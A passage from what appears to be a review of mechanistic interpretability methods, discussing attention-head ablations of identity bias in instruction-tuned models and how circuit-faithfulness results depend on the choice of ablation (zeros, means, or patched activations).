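A classifier was trained to distinguish matched from mismatched prompts by how much each head attended from the identities to the item. This gave two or three candidate heads per model. The main edit blocked attention from the associated identity to the item in those heads, which was predicted to weaken binding. One control blocked attention from the unassociated identity instead. The other blocked the associated identity's attention in 100 random sets of heads from the same layers. The table shows the change in binding strength for models trained to follow instructions.

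| Model | Original binding strength | Associated identity blocked | Unassociated identity blocked | Random heads (mean ± standard deviation) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 3.45 | −23.5% | +5.8% | −0.2 ± 1.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.95 | −13.2% | +5.6% | +0.2 ± 1.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | −16.4% | +5.9% | 0.0 ± 0.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.91 | −12.3% | +5.3% | −0.2 ± 0.8% |

None of the 400 random sets matched the selected heads. Blocking the same heads also weakened binding by 9.0% to 17.4% in the base models, the versions before instruction training, but Floro and Benedetto did not run the random control on those models. In the instruction-trained models' generated answers, blocking the heads lowered the share of cultural questions answered with the associated identity by 2.2 to 4.5 points, while equal treatment on neutral questions rose by 0.1 to 1.2 points.

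These results are good evidence that the models' preference depends partly on the blocked connections. But the random heads are a weak control, because the researchers chose the binding heads because they attend to these connections, and a typical head may hardly do so. The unassociated identity may also attend less to the item, so blocking it may remove less attention weight. Floro and Benedetto do not report how much attention each knockout removed. Still, less of the same general damage would not explain why the control strengthened binding.

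They also don't say what they block in the mismatched prompt, which lacks the associated identity. If they block nothing there, any general effect of the edit changes only one of the two scores, so subtracting one from the other doesn't cancel it. Another measurement avoids this problem because it uses only matched prompts. It takes the probability that the model gave to the two identities and calculates the associated identity's share. Blocking the associated identity lowered this share by 0.016 to 0.082 in the instruction-trained models, and blocking the unassociated identity never lowered it.

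Three other doubts remain. First, the researchers selected and tested the heads on the same distinction, as they acknowledge, so a test on items not used to select the heads would be stronger. Second, the heads may retrieve the association as well as apply it to the decision. When the researchers asked only which identity the item is most associated with, the same knockout weakened the effect by 4.8% to 31.1%. Third, most of the binding strength remains after the edit. Floro and Benedetto call their 9% to 23% a lower bound on the heads' involvement, since later layers may compensate. That does not strictly follow, because the redistributed attention could also do harm of its own.

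### Do the methods find a known mechanism?

Researchers can test their methods on models whose workings they already know. The tool Tracr builds such models by compiling a short program directly into the weights of a small transformer. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, used two Tracr models to test three methods for finding circuits, the parts of a model that perform a particular task.

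One model calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Replacing the signal on this connection with zeros removes that information, and the model fails. Replacing it with the signal from another input leaves the model's output unchanged. The three methods used replacements from other inputs, or approximated them, but earlier researchers had compared their results with the circuit that zeros would reveal, so the methods appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues instead compared the results with the circuit that matched the type of replacement, and adapted two of the methods to work on connections, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

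Compiled models are much simpler than trained ones, and *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) warns that results may not carry over. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) train transformers to follow a chosen algorithm while preventing parts outside the intended circuit from affecting the output. These models are more realistic than compiled ones but still have a known answer.

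Planting a shortcut in a model gives less complete ground truth, because the experimenter knows which words the model uses but not how it uses them. Pruthi and colleagues' gender classifiers can serve as a test of this kind. Deleting attention to the pronouns revealed one model's reliance on them but not the BiLSTM's.

### How much do the results depend on the ablation?

Studies of trained models also show that the result depends on the choice of edit. Miller and colleagues re-examined a circuit in GPT-2 small that chooses between "Mary" and "John". Its discoverers had replaced all activations outside the circuit with averages and found that 87% of the logit difference remained. Editing connections instead of whole components gave much higher scores, with a median well over 100% in one version. Using activations from another prompt instead of averages gave lower scores.

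The order of averaging also affects the score. Suppose an edit lowers the logit difference from 4 to 2 on one prompt and raises it from 0.5 to 1 on another. The edited differences are 50% and 200% of the originals, which average to 125%, but dividing the average edited difference by the average original difference gives 67%. A prompt with an original difference near zero can dominate the average of the percentages, which probably explains why some prompts had scores of tens of thousands of percent.

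In later studies, conclusions changed with the type of ablation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested whether circuits work better on the group of inputs used to find them. The advantage was significant in every model when activations were replaced with those from another input, but in no model when they were replaced with averages. When they were replaced with zeros, the advantage disappeared, and in two models it reversed. In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), switching to averages reduced the accuracy of some circuits to zero, while another circuit kept an accuracy of 0.92.

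Some results depend less on the choice of edit. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that learns from examples to add one to every sum. Removing the relevant heads returned the model to ordinary addition in every case with each of three kinds of replacement.

Zhang and Nanda recommend taking replacements from natural prompts that differ only in the detail under study. In the "Mary" and "John" task, the heads that copy the answer normally give the right name 0.58 of their attention. Their attention followed the swap when the researchers replaced one name with the other, but split between the two names (0.26 and 0.21) when they added noise to the name, so the noise disrupted the heads as well as removing information.

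A random prompt is not a good substitute for a matched one. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) replaced the activations of half the attention neurons in Mistral-7B. Next-word accuracy fell from 60% to 48–51% when the replacements were zeros, averages or each neuron's most common value, and to 18–27% when they were activations from random characters, random tokens or unrelated generated text.

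For an attention edit, the matched prompt must also make the model attend differently. A head may attend to the subject equally in "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Copying its attention weights from one prompt to the other would then change nothing, even if the answer depends entirely on that attention. Swapping "Mary" and "John" is a better test because it changes where the heads attend.

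Natural replacements also miss whatever the two prompts have in common. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that good scores were easier to get with patching than with averages, but that the circuits were less complete. A matched prompt is therefore suited to explaining why the model chose "Mary" over "John", but not why it produced a name at all.

### When two edits disagree

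If two edits disagree, the experimenter should report both results and identify the assumption on which the edits differ. In the compiled model, replacing the connection's values with zeros damaged the output, but replacing them with values from another input did not. This shows that the connection carries information that the model needs but that is the same for every input. A third edit can test such an explanation by changing only the disputed assumption. Here, the experimenter could scramble only the position information on the connection, which should make the model fail again.

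*Deneb-Vritra* reports a similar result for a version of Laya trained to follow descriptions when names conflict with them. The model still used the names, but the descriptions usually outweighed them. Blocking attention to the descriptions raised the shortcut rate from 11.2% to 55.9%. Blocking attention to the names lowered it from 11.2% to 4.7%, which on its own would suggest that the names hardly mattered.
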